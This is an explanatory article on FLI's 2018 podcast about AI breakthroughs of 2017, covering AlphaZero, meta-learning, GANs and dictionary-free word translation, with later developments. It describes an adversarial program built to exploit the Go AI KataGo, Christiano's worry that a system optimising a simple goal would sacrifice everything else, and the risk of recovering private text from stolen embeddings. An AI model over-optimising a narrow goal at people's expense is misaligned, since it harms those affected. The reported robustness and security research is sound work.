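# The Future of Life Institute's January 2018 podcast on the AI breakthroughs and challenges of 2017

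## The episode and the year it reviewed

The Future of Life Institute's *Top AI Breakthroughs and Challenges of 2017*, released on 31 January 2018, is a podcast episode in which two researchers look back on work in artificial intelligence during 2017. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technologies such as AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Ariel Conn, who ran its media and outreach, interviewed Richard Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects, and Chelsea Finn, a PhD candidate in computer science at UC Berkeley who studied how robots can learn.

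Conn normally prepared her own questions, but for this episode Mallah and Finn chose the topics and emailed them to her beforehand. Most were technical advances that, as Conn put it, may not have excited the general media. The list therefore reflects what two specialists found exciting, and each had a stake in part of it. Finn named meta-learning as a breakthrough and had written one of the year's main papers on it. Mallah ended by recommending a grants programme that FLI was running.

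The conversation opened with AlphaZero, the only topic that had made headlines. This program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Mallah then described a method for translating words between two languages without learning from any translated texts. Finn followed with meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. The group next discussed two safety papers, both about getting a machine to do what people want when nobody can write that down exactly. They talked briefly about Finn's own robots and then about better ways of explaining research. After that they discussed generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of networks that learn to produce artificial images, and the danger of fake video. They discussed fairness in machine learning last,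 before Conn asked both guests what they hoped to see in 2018. Finn hoped for progress in meta-learning and in robotics, which she thought still had a long way to go.

### The three speakers since 2018

Finn finished her doctorate in 2018 with a thesis called *Learning to Learn with Gradients*. Her curriculum vitae lists a research post at Google from 2018 to 2024, an assistant professorship at Stanford since 2019, and Physical Intelligence, the robotics company she co-founded in 2024. In August 2026, TIME magazine put her on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI. According to the magazine's *Chelsea Finn* (2026), other researchers have cited her 2017 meta-learning paper more than 20,000 times.

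In 2018, alongside his FLI post, Mallah was head of AI research at the recruiting firm Avrio AI and chief data scientist at MarketMuse, a content-planning company he had co-founded. He later founded the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), which works on risk assessment and policy. SCAI's *Richard MALLAH* (2025) lists him as CARMA's executive director in April 2025, and CARMA's *Our Team* also lists him as FLI's part-time Principal AI Safety Strategist.

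Conn left the institute in 2019 and founded Mag10 Media, a science communication organisation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Ariel Conn*. Her more recent work is largely about weapons. GESDA's *Ariel Conn* lists her as co-founder and president of Tango Future and head of a research group on autonomy and AI in defence systems at the engineering body IEEE's standards association. She also helped found Global Shield, a non-profit that works with governments on catastrophic risk, as HCSS's *GC REAIM Expert* notes.

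### Some machine-learning terms

Mallah and Finn used technical terms without much explanation, but a listener could have learned the basics from the previous year's edition, *AI Breakthroughs with Ian Goodfellow and Richard Mallah* (Conn, 2017). In it, Conn asked Goodfellow, the inventor of GANs and then a research scientist at OpenAI, what a neural network is. He described a large collection of simple computing units, loosely modelled on neurons, that each respond to a pattern in their input. When many units form a chain, the later ones come to respond to quite complicated patterns, such as the face of a particular celebrity.

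The behavior of such a network depends on the strengths of the connections between its units, and training adjusts those strengths. Training needs a formula that measures the network's error. Goodfellow compared the formula to a valley in which the lowest point is the best performance. The training program finds which direction is downhill from the network's current position, moves a little that way, and repeats. In symbols, one step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the connection strengths, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent, and Goodfellow traced it back to at least the 1840s. Backpropagation, the method for computing the slope in a network with many layers, dates in practice from the 1980s.

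In supervised learning, people label examples with the right answers, such as "dog" or "cat" for millions of photographs, and the network learns to reproduce the labels. In unsupervised learning, the system has to find structure in unlabeled data, as the word-translation method does.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A reward function scores the system's actions, and training pushes it towards behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy. In Go, the policy takes a board position and gives the moves worth considering, and the reward depends on who wins the game. Finn spoke of AlphaZero as a step towards unsupervised learning, by which she meant learning without human examples. On stricter definitions, AlphaZero uses reinforcement learning, because it is scored on the result of every game. The distinction matters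 for the rest of the episode because reinforcement learning needs a reward function, which a game supplies and, as Finn pointed out, the real world does not.

### A short-lived yearly series

The January 2017 edition covered 2016, when DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Mallah and Goodfellow spent much of it on the history of neural networks. A third edition, *AI Breakthroughs and Challenges in 2018 with David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy*, followed on 31 January 2019. Krueger was a PhD candidate at the University of Montreal and Yampolskiy a professor at the University of Louisville. They discussed robot hands, DeepMind's AlphaFold, deepfakes, European data-protection law and why talk of "breakthroughs" can mislead. The Future of Life Institute called the podcast "annual" in its notes.

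The Future of Life Institute's online episode list, as of June 2026, contains three breakthroughs editions and none after January 2019. A year later the podcast instead carried two conversations about identity and the nature of reality (Kumar, 2020, *FLI January, 2020 Newsletter*). Conn hosted all three editions and left in 2019, which is a likely reason the series ended. The closest thing to a successor is an April 2020 episode, listed on podm8, in which Buck Shlegeris and Rohin Shah reviewed two years of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

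In a separate year-end programme, which ran until at least December 2019, FLI's own staff talked about their work. In the instalment of 21 December 2017, Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017), FLI's president, Max Tegmark, was glad that more than a thousand AI researchers had signed the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines that FLI had drawn up that year, because the principles explicitly mention superintelligence and existential risk. His colleague Anthony Aguirre worried that the expected dates for powerful AI were getting closer. By contrast, in the January episode six weeks later, Mallah and Finn talked almost entirely about systems that already existed.

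### What others picked, and what nobody on the podcast mentioned

In December 2017, the news site Axios asked nine people in and around the field a similar question for *The biggest AI stories of 2017*. Andrew Ng, the head of Landing.AI, and Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, both named Libratus, a program that had beaten four top professionals at no-limit Texas hold 'em poker. Moore was praising his own university's work, but Ng, who was not, thought Libratus had taken much more innovation than AlphaGo.

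Neither guest mentioned Libratus, though it would have fitted well into the podcast. Conn asked what the next step would be from games with strict rules towards the messier real world, and Mallah suggested, among other things, environments that a system can only partly observe. Poker is such an environment because players hide their cards and bluff, and Libratus had already coped with that.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, was less enthusiastic about the year as a whole. He saw progress on many fronts but nothing as spectacular as AlphaGo in 2016 or the use of neural networks for translation in 2014. His list of the best advances included AlphaZero, as did Finn's and Mallah's. He also named neural architecture search, which uses networks to design other networks and is related to the automated machine learning that Finn mentioned under meta-learning.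 Azeem Azhar, a writer on technology, chose two works on prejudice and fairness in algorithms, a topic the podcast also covered. Been Kim of Google Brain chose a topic the podcast guests left out, interpretability, which is the study of how to make a model's answers understandable to people.

The largest omission is also on Hinton's list, where he described it, without giving its title, as machine translation that uses "attention" and does without recurrence or convolutions. That description fits *Attention Is All You Need*, which Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, published in June 2017. The paper introduced the transformer, a network that relates every word in a passage directly to the others, whereas earlier translation systems mostly worked through a sentence one word after another. *Biggest AI Stories of 2019* reported that many of the models leading the language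 benchmarks that year were transformers. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 was also a transformer, and it could translate and answer trivia questions without special training for either. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces today's chatbots and agents back to GPT-3. Transformers were later used in robotics as well. According to AI Engineer, Finn's own company released a tool that lets them learn robot control by predicting the next piece of a movement, much as a language model predicts the next word.

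Blaming the guests for this would be unfair, because in 2017 the transformer was a better translation system and almost nobody was predicting what it would become. FLI's podcast covered the paper a year later, in the edition with Krueger and Yampolskiy. Similarly, Greg Diamos of Baidu told Axios that medical AI had impressed him most, and did not mention *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, which he and his Baidu colleagues posted that same December. The paper found that a network's error falls along a regular curve as its training data grows. Companies later spent billions on larger models because of regularities of that sort.

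### Distill

On better communication, Finn praised researchers who wrote blog posts about their work, and above all Distill, an online journal that she associated with Chris Olah, then at Google Brain. Olah and Shan Carter had launched it in March 2017. Its articles were web pages with interactive animations and diagrams that let readers, for example, change a setting in an algorithm and watch the result. Distill was peer-reviewed, and its editors also helped authors rework their drafts and figures, often extensively. Finn called the journal a big step forward for researchers and for people outside the field.

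Distill lasted a little over four years. In *Distill Hiatus* (July 2021), the editors announced a one-year break that might become indefinite, and the journal has not resumed. They were burnt-out volunteers, and they had come to doubt that an editor who had spent months improving an article could judge it impartially. Authors also no longer obviously needed a journal for this kind of work, because they could publish interactive articles on their own websites and find readers there.

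That is largely what happened. Olah co-founded the AI company Anthropic, whose interpretability researchers have published long illustrated articles on their own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, since December 2021. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, opened a reviewed track for blog posts in 2022. Finn was right about the format but too hopeful about the institution. An independent venue disappeared with Distill, since a laboratory that publishes on its own website also decides what appears there.

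### The 2018 grants

Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, comes up only once in the January 2018 episode, in Mallah's answer to the last question. He hoped that FLI's new grants would lead to useful safety papers and help make general intelligence "something that we don't need to fear as much".

He had announced the programme in the December episode. FLI had paid for a broader round of AI safety research three years earlier, and other funders had since begun supporting work on near-term problems. Tegmark argued that research on the safety of superintelligence still had virtually no funding. The new round would therefore support theoretical work, or work on existing systems, that would probably still be relevant when general AI arrived.

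In July 2018 FLI awarded about $2 million, a small sum even then, to ten projects. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received a grant to study mathematically how to control an idealised general AI, and Allan Dafoe received one for work on AI governance. Other grants went to Owain Evans at Oxford, Dorsa Sadigh and Stefano Ermon at Stanford, Peter Stone at the University of Texas and Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT.

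The Anh Han of Teesside University, a less famous recipient, produced one of the more interesting results, on races between AI developers. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts modelled developers who can either take safety precautions, which take money and time, or skip them and move faster at the risk of a disaster. When the prize is close, developers who skip precautions tend to win, and society can be worse off for it, so regulation helps. But private and public interests conflict only for certain combinations of risk and timing. When the prize is far away, society sometimes gains from more risk-taking, so a safety rule applied everywhere would do harm. Han and his colleagues had no data on real AI races to test the model against. To apply it, a regulator would chiefly need to know how near the prize is and how likely a disaster is,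 and in 2020 people could only guess at both.

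## AlphaZero, meta-learning and the step from games to robots

AlphaZero was the third in a line of DeepMind programs. The first, AlphaGo, trained on the games of human experts before it began to play against itself. It beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, a win that experts had thought was at least ten years away, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026). AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and used no human games. It had one neural network instead of AlphaGo's two, according to DeepMind (2017), and it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

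In December 2017 AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi. DeepMind first had to remove some features that only suit Go. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training examples from each position. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. AlphaZero also had to allow for draws. It updated its network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero had replaced its best player only when a challenger won 55% of their test games.

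### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a board position as input. It outputs p, a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v, an estimate of how the game will end, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

Training starts from random connection strengths, so at first both outputs are useless. The program therefore does not choose moves directly from p. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by simulating lines of play, 800 for each move during training. At every position along a line, the search favours moves with a high p, moves that have led to high values of v, and moves it has seldom tried. It picks the move a with the largest Q(a) + C·p(a)·√N / (1 + N(a)), where Q(a) is the average v found after that move, N(a)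 is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and C sets how much the search explores.

The share of simulations that went through each move then becomes a new list of probabilities, π. Suppose the network gave a knight move a probability of 0.2, but 600 of the 800 simulations chose it. Its entry in π is 0.75. Because π rests on looking ahead, it is usually better than p. The program chooses its moves from π, for both sides, until the game ends with a result z. Gradient descent then adjusts the connection strengths θ to reduce this error:

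l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the predicted result is far from the real one. The second shrinks as p approaches π, so training pushes the knight move's probability from 0.2 towards 0.75. The third, a regularisation term, penalises large connection strengths, which makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games. A better network makes the next searches stronger, and those searches give the network better targets.

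Most chess programs before AlphaZero used alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides, so one badly misjudged position can determine the result. AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so its neural network's errors tend to cancel out. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is why the search and the network work well together.

Finn concluded that AlphaZero was stronger because DeepMind had removed the human input. There is decent evidence for this, since DeepMind had also trained a version of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games, and the self-taught version beat it within a day. But AlphaZero did not learn "completely on its own", in Finn's words, because it had perfect knowledge of the rules. Its search used them to work out the position after every move and to recognise a win.

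### The matches and the objections to them

DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to generate the practice games, and 64 newer ones to train the network. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training. AlphaZero then played 100-game matches against Stockfish, the shogi champion Elmo, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

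Chess players were impressed, but some questioned the match conditions. In Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had something like his laptop. His comparison was wrong for the match itself, in which AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs and Stockfish used 64 processor threads. It was fairer for the training, which took four hours on 5,000 chips, the equivalent of more than two years on one chip.

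Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, had more precise objections. A fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, though its developers had put a lot of work into how it chooses when to spend longer on a move. The version was a year old, ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for storing positions. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.

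DeepMind played a rematch in early 2018, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), and published the results that December. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* reported that Stockfish now had 32 gigabytes of memory for positions and a database of solved endgames.

| | December 2017 | Rematch |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
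| Stockfish's set-up | 64 threads, 1 GB for positions | 44 processor cores, 32 GB for positions |
| Chess, against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi, against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% wins |
| Go, against AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% wins |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% of the chess games to 84%, but AlphaZero won about 26 games for each one it lost. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish, and that it beat Stockfish when AlphaZero had a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. Stockfish won more games when it used a book of prepared openings, partly because AlphaZero varied its own first moves at random to avoid repeating games. None of this was public when Finn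 and Mallah spoke, so they were relying on the weaker match.

Romstad had also wondered whether volunteers could pool their computers to build an open program of the same kind. Volunteers did so with Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in the final of the main computer championship in 2019. In 2020, Stockfish's developers gave it a small neural network for judging positions but kept alpha-beta search, and it has mostly been the top program since. The older programs' handwritten rules for judging positions were apparently a bigger weakness than their search method.

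### Mallah's comparison with capability amplification

Mallah was excited that AlphaZero's training resembled capability amplification, an idea from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had drawn the same comparison in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero came out. In his scheme, a developer amplifies a weak system by calling it many times to get a better answer than it could give in one call. The developer then distils the result by training the system to give the better answer directly, and repeats the process. In AlphaGo Zero, the weak system is the network, tree search amplifies it, and training the network's move probabilities p towards the search probabilities π distils the result.

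Outside games, the system might answer a hard question by splitting it into parts, answering each part separately and combining the answers. Christiano cared about this for safety reasons. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that covers everything people care about, but amplification needs only a way to improve a system. If the improvement also preserves the system's good intentions, a developer could repeat it until the system was both powerful and safe. Christiano did not think tree search would work for this, because searching hard for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would sacrifice everything else to that goal. He had more hope for letting a well-meaning system think longer. In 2017 he gave the strategy perhaps a 50% chance of eventually working for the best systems of one important type.

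Mallah's comparison describes the training loop accurately, but he did not mention the role of z. However badly AlphaZero misjudges a position, the game eventually ends, and the first term of the error formula uses the result, z, to correct v. A system that splits up questions has no such outside check. If it splits them badly, or makes the same mistake in every part, distillation copies the mistake and the next round builds on it. Good parts also do not guarantee a good whole, since each part can work without taking account of what the others are doing. And a network that learns to match a slower, safer process on its training examples may still behave differently on new ones.

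The lack of a referee has since affected AI's abilities as well as its safety. AI companies now train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems because a computer can check the answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that progress on such tasks has been rapid, but they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. One round of rejections can show a gap but is weak evidence that it is growing, and Kapoor and colleagues were launching a research organisation whose agenda partly depends on the claim. Even so, such a gap is roughly what AlphaZero's design would lead one to expect, because much of the method's strength comes from a reliable z, the result of the game, and a research paper has no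 equivalent.

### Leaving the board

When Conn asked about the step from games to the real world, Finn cautioned that nobody could simulate the full physics of the real world, whereas a computer can simulate a board game or a video game perfectly, which lets a program gather many lifetimes of experience. A roboticist is limited by the number of robots, a medical researcher by the number of patients, and both by the consequences of failure.

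AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, or nearly 1,400 a second. Finn's 2017 robot experiment, by comparison, used about 1,300 demonstrations in all.

Mallah replied that there were steps in between. Besides hidden information, researchers could add chance, or continuous movement in place of separate moves. A modified AlphaZero would probably make progress on these, he said, as long as researchers could still simulate the task. Given that condition, the two guests disagreed less than they seemed to.

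DeepMind took one of the steps in 2019 with MuZero, which is given no rules for its search. It learns its own model of the game and searches with that, predicting only what it needs for planning: the reward, the value of a position and the likely moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go and set records on Atari video games. But it still needed about 20 billion frames of practice for each Atari game, all from a perfect simulator.

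Simulation also turned out to be more useful for robots than Finn's answer implied, even when it was imperfect. In 2019 OpenAI used only simulation to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube. The engineers could not copy real physics exactly, so they kept varying the friction, the size of the cube and many other properties in the simulator until the policy could also work on a real hand. The hand managed the hardest scrambles only about one time in five.

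A perfect simulator, however, does not guarantee a reliable player. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) admitted in *AlphaZero*, their announcement of the rematch, that AI systems often fail when a task changes even slightly. Later research showed that Go programs can fail even when the task stays the same. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program built on AlphaZero's methods. Their program does not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to respond. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

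KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, but researchers found ways to beat it again. Self-play gives a program experience of the positions it reaches against itself, and KataGo had not learned to handle this ring. Finn suggested that removing human input might lead to better systems. It did produce stronger ones, but they had gaps that a human opponent could find and exploit.

### Meta-learning

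Finn's own answer to the shortage of real-world data was meta-learning, which aims to reuse data from earlier tasks so that a machine needs less for each new one. A system that starts every task from scratch needs a lot of data each time, whereas a person who has spent years learning to recognise objects can see one Segway in the street and recognise the next.

Finn had introduced one of the best-known methods, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), earlier in 2017 with Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine. It looks for connection strengths θ from which ordinary gradient descent can learn a new task quickly. For a task i with error Lᵢ, one step of learning gives

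θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

where α is the size of the step. A normal training method would choose θ to make the errors Lᵢ(θ) small. MAML makes the errors after the step small instead:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

The starting point θ only has to be a short step away from being good at each task, so it need not be good at any of them.

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, applied this to a robot. They had at least two demonstrations of each training task. The program took a learning step on one demonstration, measured its error on the other, and changed θ so that the same step would work better next time. The objects had moved between demonstrations, so a robot that had only memorised the first set of arm movements would have done badly on the second.

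The robot was a PR2 with a camera and a seven-jointed arm. It held an object and had to put it into the correct one of three containers, such as a cup, a plate or a bowl. People had recorded 1,293 demonstrations with about 100 objects by steering the arm with a motion controller and a virtual-reality headset. The researchers then gave the robot one demonstration of each new task, with objects it had never seen, and moved everything around. It succeeded in 90% of 72 trials. Two rival methods trained on the same data succeeded 25% of the time, which is no better than picking a container at random.

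That gap slightly overstates MAML's advantage. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more demonstrations for one of the rival methods, so it was unlikely to do well with 1,300. In a simulated pushing task with a much larger set of demonstrations, that method succeeded 78% of the time and MAML 86%. The robot experiment mainly supports the claim that MAML can work with little data, which is the usual situation in robotics. The task was also narrow, since the robot already had the object in its grip and the researchers programmed the final release by hand.

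On the podcast, Finn described a robot that could handle a new object after one demonstration "from a human". In this experiment, the human steered the robot's own arm, and the robot normally received the recorded movements as well as the video. With only the video, its success rate fell to 68%. Learning from a video of a person's hand is harder because a hand does not look like a gripper. Finn, Yu and colleagues had left that for later work and published a first version in February 2018, days after the episode came out.

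### Few-shot learning from large models

Finn was right that learning from a few examples would become important, but it mostly came about in a different way. In 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt. A user might write three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, and the model would continue the pattern. It does this without a gradient step, so its connection strengths do not change. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word in a huge and varied collection of text, which contains many patterns of that kind, and had not been trained on a list of separate tasks as MAML requires.

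OpenAI's researchers called this meta-learning too. The slow training on text corresponds to choosing θ, and reading the examples corresponds to adapting. In 2019, Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues had found that MAML's success in image recognition came mainly from the general-purpose features in θ, and that the quick adaptation step changed fairly little. If good features account for most of the success, training one big network on a lot of varied data is a simpler way to get them. Finn and colleagues had expected their robot to improve with more diverse demonstrations, and this emphasis on diversity has lasted better than MAML itself.

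### Robots in 2026

Physical Intelligence, the company Finn co-founded, works in this later style. It builds its models π0 and π0.5 (the name is unrelated to AlphaZero's π) by taking a network trained on images and text and training it further on recorded movements from many robots. In 2025 the company showed π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in its training data.

In 2017 Finn's robot was putting things into cups. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its newest models to other firms. According to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), customers upload data from their own robots, adapt a model to their task, and usually run it over the internet. One customer, Actor, uses a wheel loader with nobody in the cab to load material into a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah. Another, Almond, worked with Physical Intelligence's tools for four days to get a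 two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges off spacers for its own assembly.

These customers, however, need more than one demonstration to teach a robot a new skill. They collect demonstrations, train a model, try it on the robot, and use the failures to decide which demonstrations to collect next. Physical Intelligence mentions problems such as an inside-out garment, an ingredient that did not stay in the scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. Some early users also had network problems, which matter because the robot's model runs in a distant data centre. The company's examples are films of machines doing their job successfully, so buyers can't use them to judge how often the machines fail.

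Physical Intelligence writes that construction, surgery and warehouse automation would each take an entire company to tackle, even starting from a good general model. The limit Finn described in 2018 still applies in a weaker form. A shared model greatly reduces the data each new task needs, but somebody still has to collect the rest on a real robot.

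## Networks trained against each other: word translation and fake images

On the podcast, Mallah described a generative adversarial network (GAN) as a creator and a critic that learn in parallel. The creator, or generator, turns random numbers into something new, such as a picture. The critic, or discriminator, receives either a real picture or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, whose competition improves both. The training objective is

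min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real picture, z is a list of random numbers, G(z) is the picture the generator makes from them, D is the discriminator's probability that a picture is real, and E is an average. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V by giving real pictures a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0. It also adjusts the generator to lower V, which the generator can do only by making pictures that the discriminator rates as real.

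For any fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p is how often a picture occurs in the real data and q is how often the generator makes it. If a kind of picture is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, the best answer is 3/4. Once the generator reproduces the real data perfectly, the best answer is 1/2 for every picture, and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

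Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point, but only for networks of unlimited capacity. In practice, training can fail in two ways. If the discriminator gets too far ahead, it rejects every generated picture with near certainty, and the generator gets almost no information about how to improve. If the generator trains too long against an unchanged discriminator, it may make nearly the same picture whatever the value of z.

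### Translating words without a dictionary

The translation paper that Mallah chose, *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* by Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), uses the same contest, with a rotation in place of the generator. The researchers, most of them at Facebook, started with separate word embeddings for each language. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, 300 in this case, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Earlier researchers had noticed that embedding spaces have similar shapes in different languages and had lined them up using about 5,000 known translations, whereas Conneau and colleagues used none.

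A toy example with three words per language and two dimensions shows how this works. Each word is an arrow of the same length, so its direction alone describes it.

| English | Direction | Italian | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0° | gatto | 52° |
| dog | 20° | cane | 69° |
| bread | 90° | pane | 140° |

The discriminator receives one arrow at a time, without the word, and outputs the probability that it came from English. At first this is easy, since only English has arrows below 52°. Training then adjusts a rotation W of the English arrows to make the discriminator's task harder. A turn of 120° would put "dog" exactly on "pane", but it would leave "cat" and "bread" where Italian has no words, so the discriminator could still pick those out. A turn of 46° puts the English words at 46°, 66° and 136°, each close to an Italian word. The program can find this rotation without being told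 which words match because the gaps between the arrows are uneven. If the three words were evenly spaced, three different rotations would fit equally well.

The next step refines this rough rotation. The program looks for mutual nearest neighbours, meaning pairs in which each word is the other's closest match, and treats them as a dictionary. In the example these are cat–gatto, dog–cane and bread–pane, which would need turns of 52°, 49° and 50°. The best compromise is just over 50°. In 300 dimensions, the program finds it with a standard matrix calculation:

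W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖ = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ

X and Y hold the embeddings of the paired words in the dictionary, and W must preserve distances, as a rotation does. The program builds the dictionary from frequent words because rare words have less reliable embeddings.

The last step deals with "hubs". In spaces with many dimensions, some words lie close to a great many others and so turn up as the translation of everything. Conneau and colleagues therefore replaced ordinary closeness with

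CSLS(Wx, y) = 2cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

where the cosine is 1 for two arrows in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, and r is a word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.80 with the English word and the right translation only 0.75. If r is 0.70 for the hub, 0.50 for the right translation and 0.60 for the English word, the hub scores 0.30 and the right translation 0.40.

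From English to Italian, the program's first choice was correct for 66.2% of 1,500 test words, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a dictionary. Mallah's statement that the method beats supervised ones "in some cases" is therefore accurate, but the supervised method was the researchers' own baseline. Most of the improvement over earlier work came from switching to embeddings trained on Wikipedia, which raised the two methods' scores by about 20 points, from 45.1% and 44.9% with an older set. The dictionary still helped a lot with more distant languages. The method that used one scored 51.7% from English to Russian and 42.7% from English to Chinese, compared with 44.0% and 32.5% for the program.

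### The universal translator

Mallah compared the method to the universal translator in *Star Trek*, which takes in enough of an alien language to match its concepts with known ones. Like the translator, the method doesn't start with a dictionary, but it translates only single words. When Conneau and colleagues used it to translate Esperanto sentences word by word, the meaning was mostly clear, despite mistakes such as translating *mi* ("I") as "sorry". Other researchers soon used dictionaries produced this way as a starting point for systems that translate whole sentences.

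The more serious difficulty is that the two spaces need similar shapes. Finn explained on the podcast that the texts in the two languages don't have to be translations of each other. But Wikipedia's editions cover many of the same subjects, which helps. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that the method did much worse when the texts came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. Human and alien texts would presumably differ even more.

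Søgaard and colleagues also tried languages that the original paper had left out. From English, the method got 81.9% of words right in Spanish and 45.1% in Hungarian, but less than 0.1% in Finnish, Estonian and Greek. Using a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words did not help. The researchers suspected complicated grammar, though the number of grammatical cases can't be the whole explanation, because Hungarian and Finnish both have more than ten. Giving the program the words that both languages spell identically, which takes very little effort, raised the scores to 28.0% for Finnish and 43.0% for Greek.

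About one run in ten did succeed for these three languages, roughly matching Turkish (32.7%). This suggests that a usable rotation often existed but the training failed to find it. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018) showed this more clearly in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* by "translating" English into English. The method matched 99.7% of words when the embeddings came from two separate samples of Wikipedia. It matched none when they came from two different algorithms, although a program with a dictionary could align the same embeddings almost perfectly. The discriminator had become too good at telling the two sets apart for the rotation to recover.

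Later methods were more reliable. Accuracy had been zero for pairs such as English and Japanese, but Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) reached between 14% and 56% for four Asian languages in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*. The review *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a method that can align even English and Finnish without the failures of adversarial training.

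In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) revived the adversarial approach to translate between the embedding spaces of different AI models, using embeddings of whole passages of English instead of single words. Their program, vec2vec, also has to return each embedding to its starting point when translating it to the other space and back, and to preserve the distances between passages. Across 20 combinations of models, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one of 8,192 embeddings between 82% and 100% of the time. On medical records, which differ from the training text, the range was 1% to 100%. Training was still unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

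This goes well beyond what failed in 2018, and it matters for security because companies store embeddings of private documents in databases. A thief might be able to extract information from stolen embeddings without knowing which model produced them. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues recovered some information from as many as 80% of a sample of 50 corporate emails. But both models in each pair had learned from human writing, so the result gives little support to the idea that the method would work on an alien language.

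### Pictures in 2017 and afterwards

Until 2017, GANs could make sharp pictures only at small sizes. Large pictures give the discriminator more detail to use, so it spots fakes too easily. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by starting with pictures of 4 × 4 pixels and adding layers to both networks during training. The networks learned the overall layout of a face first and the details later. The generator produced convincing portraits, at 1024 × 1024 pixels, of people who do not exist.

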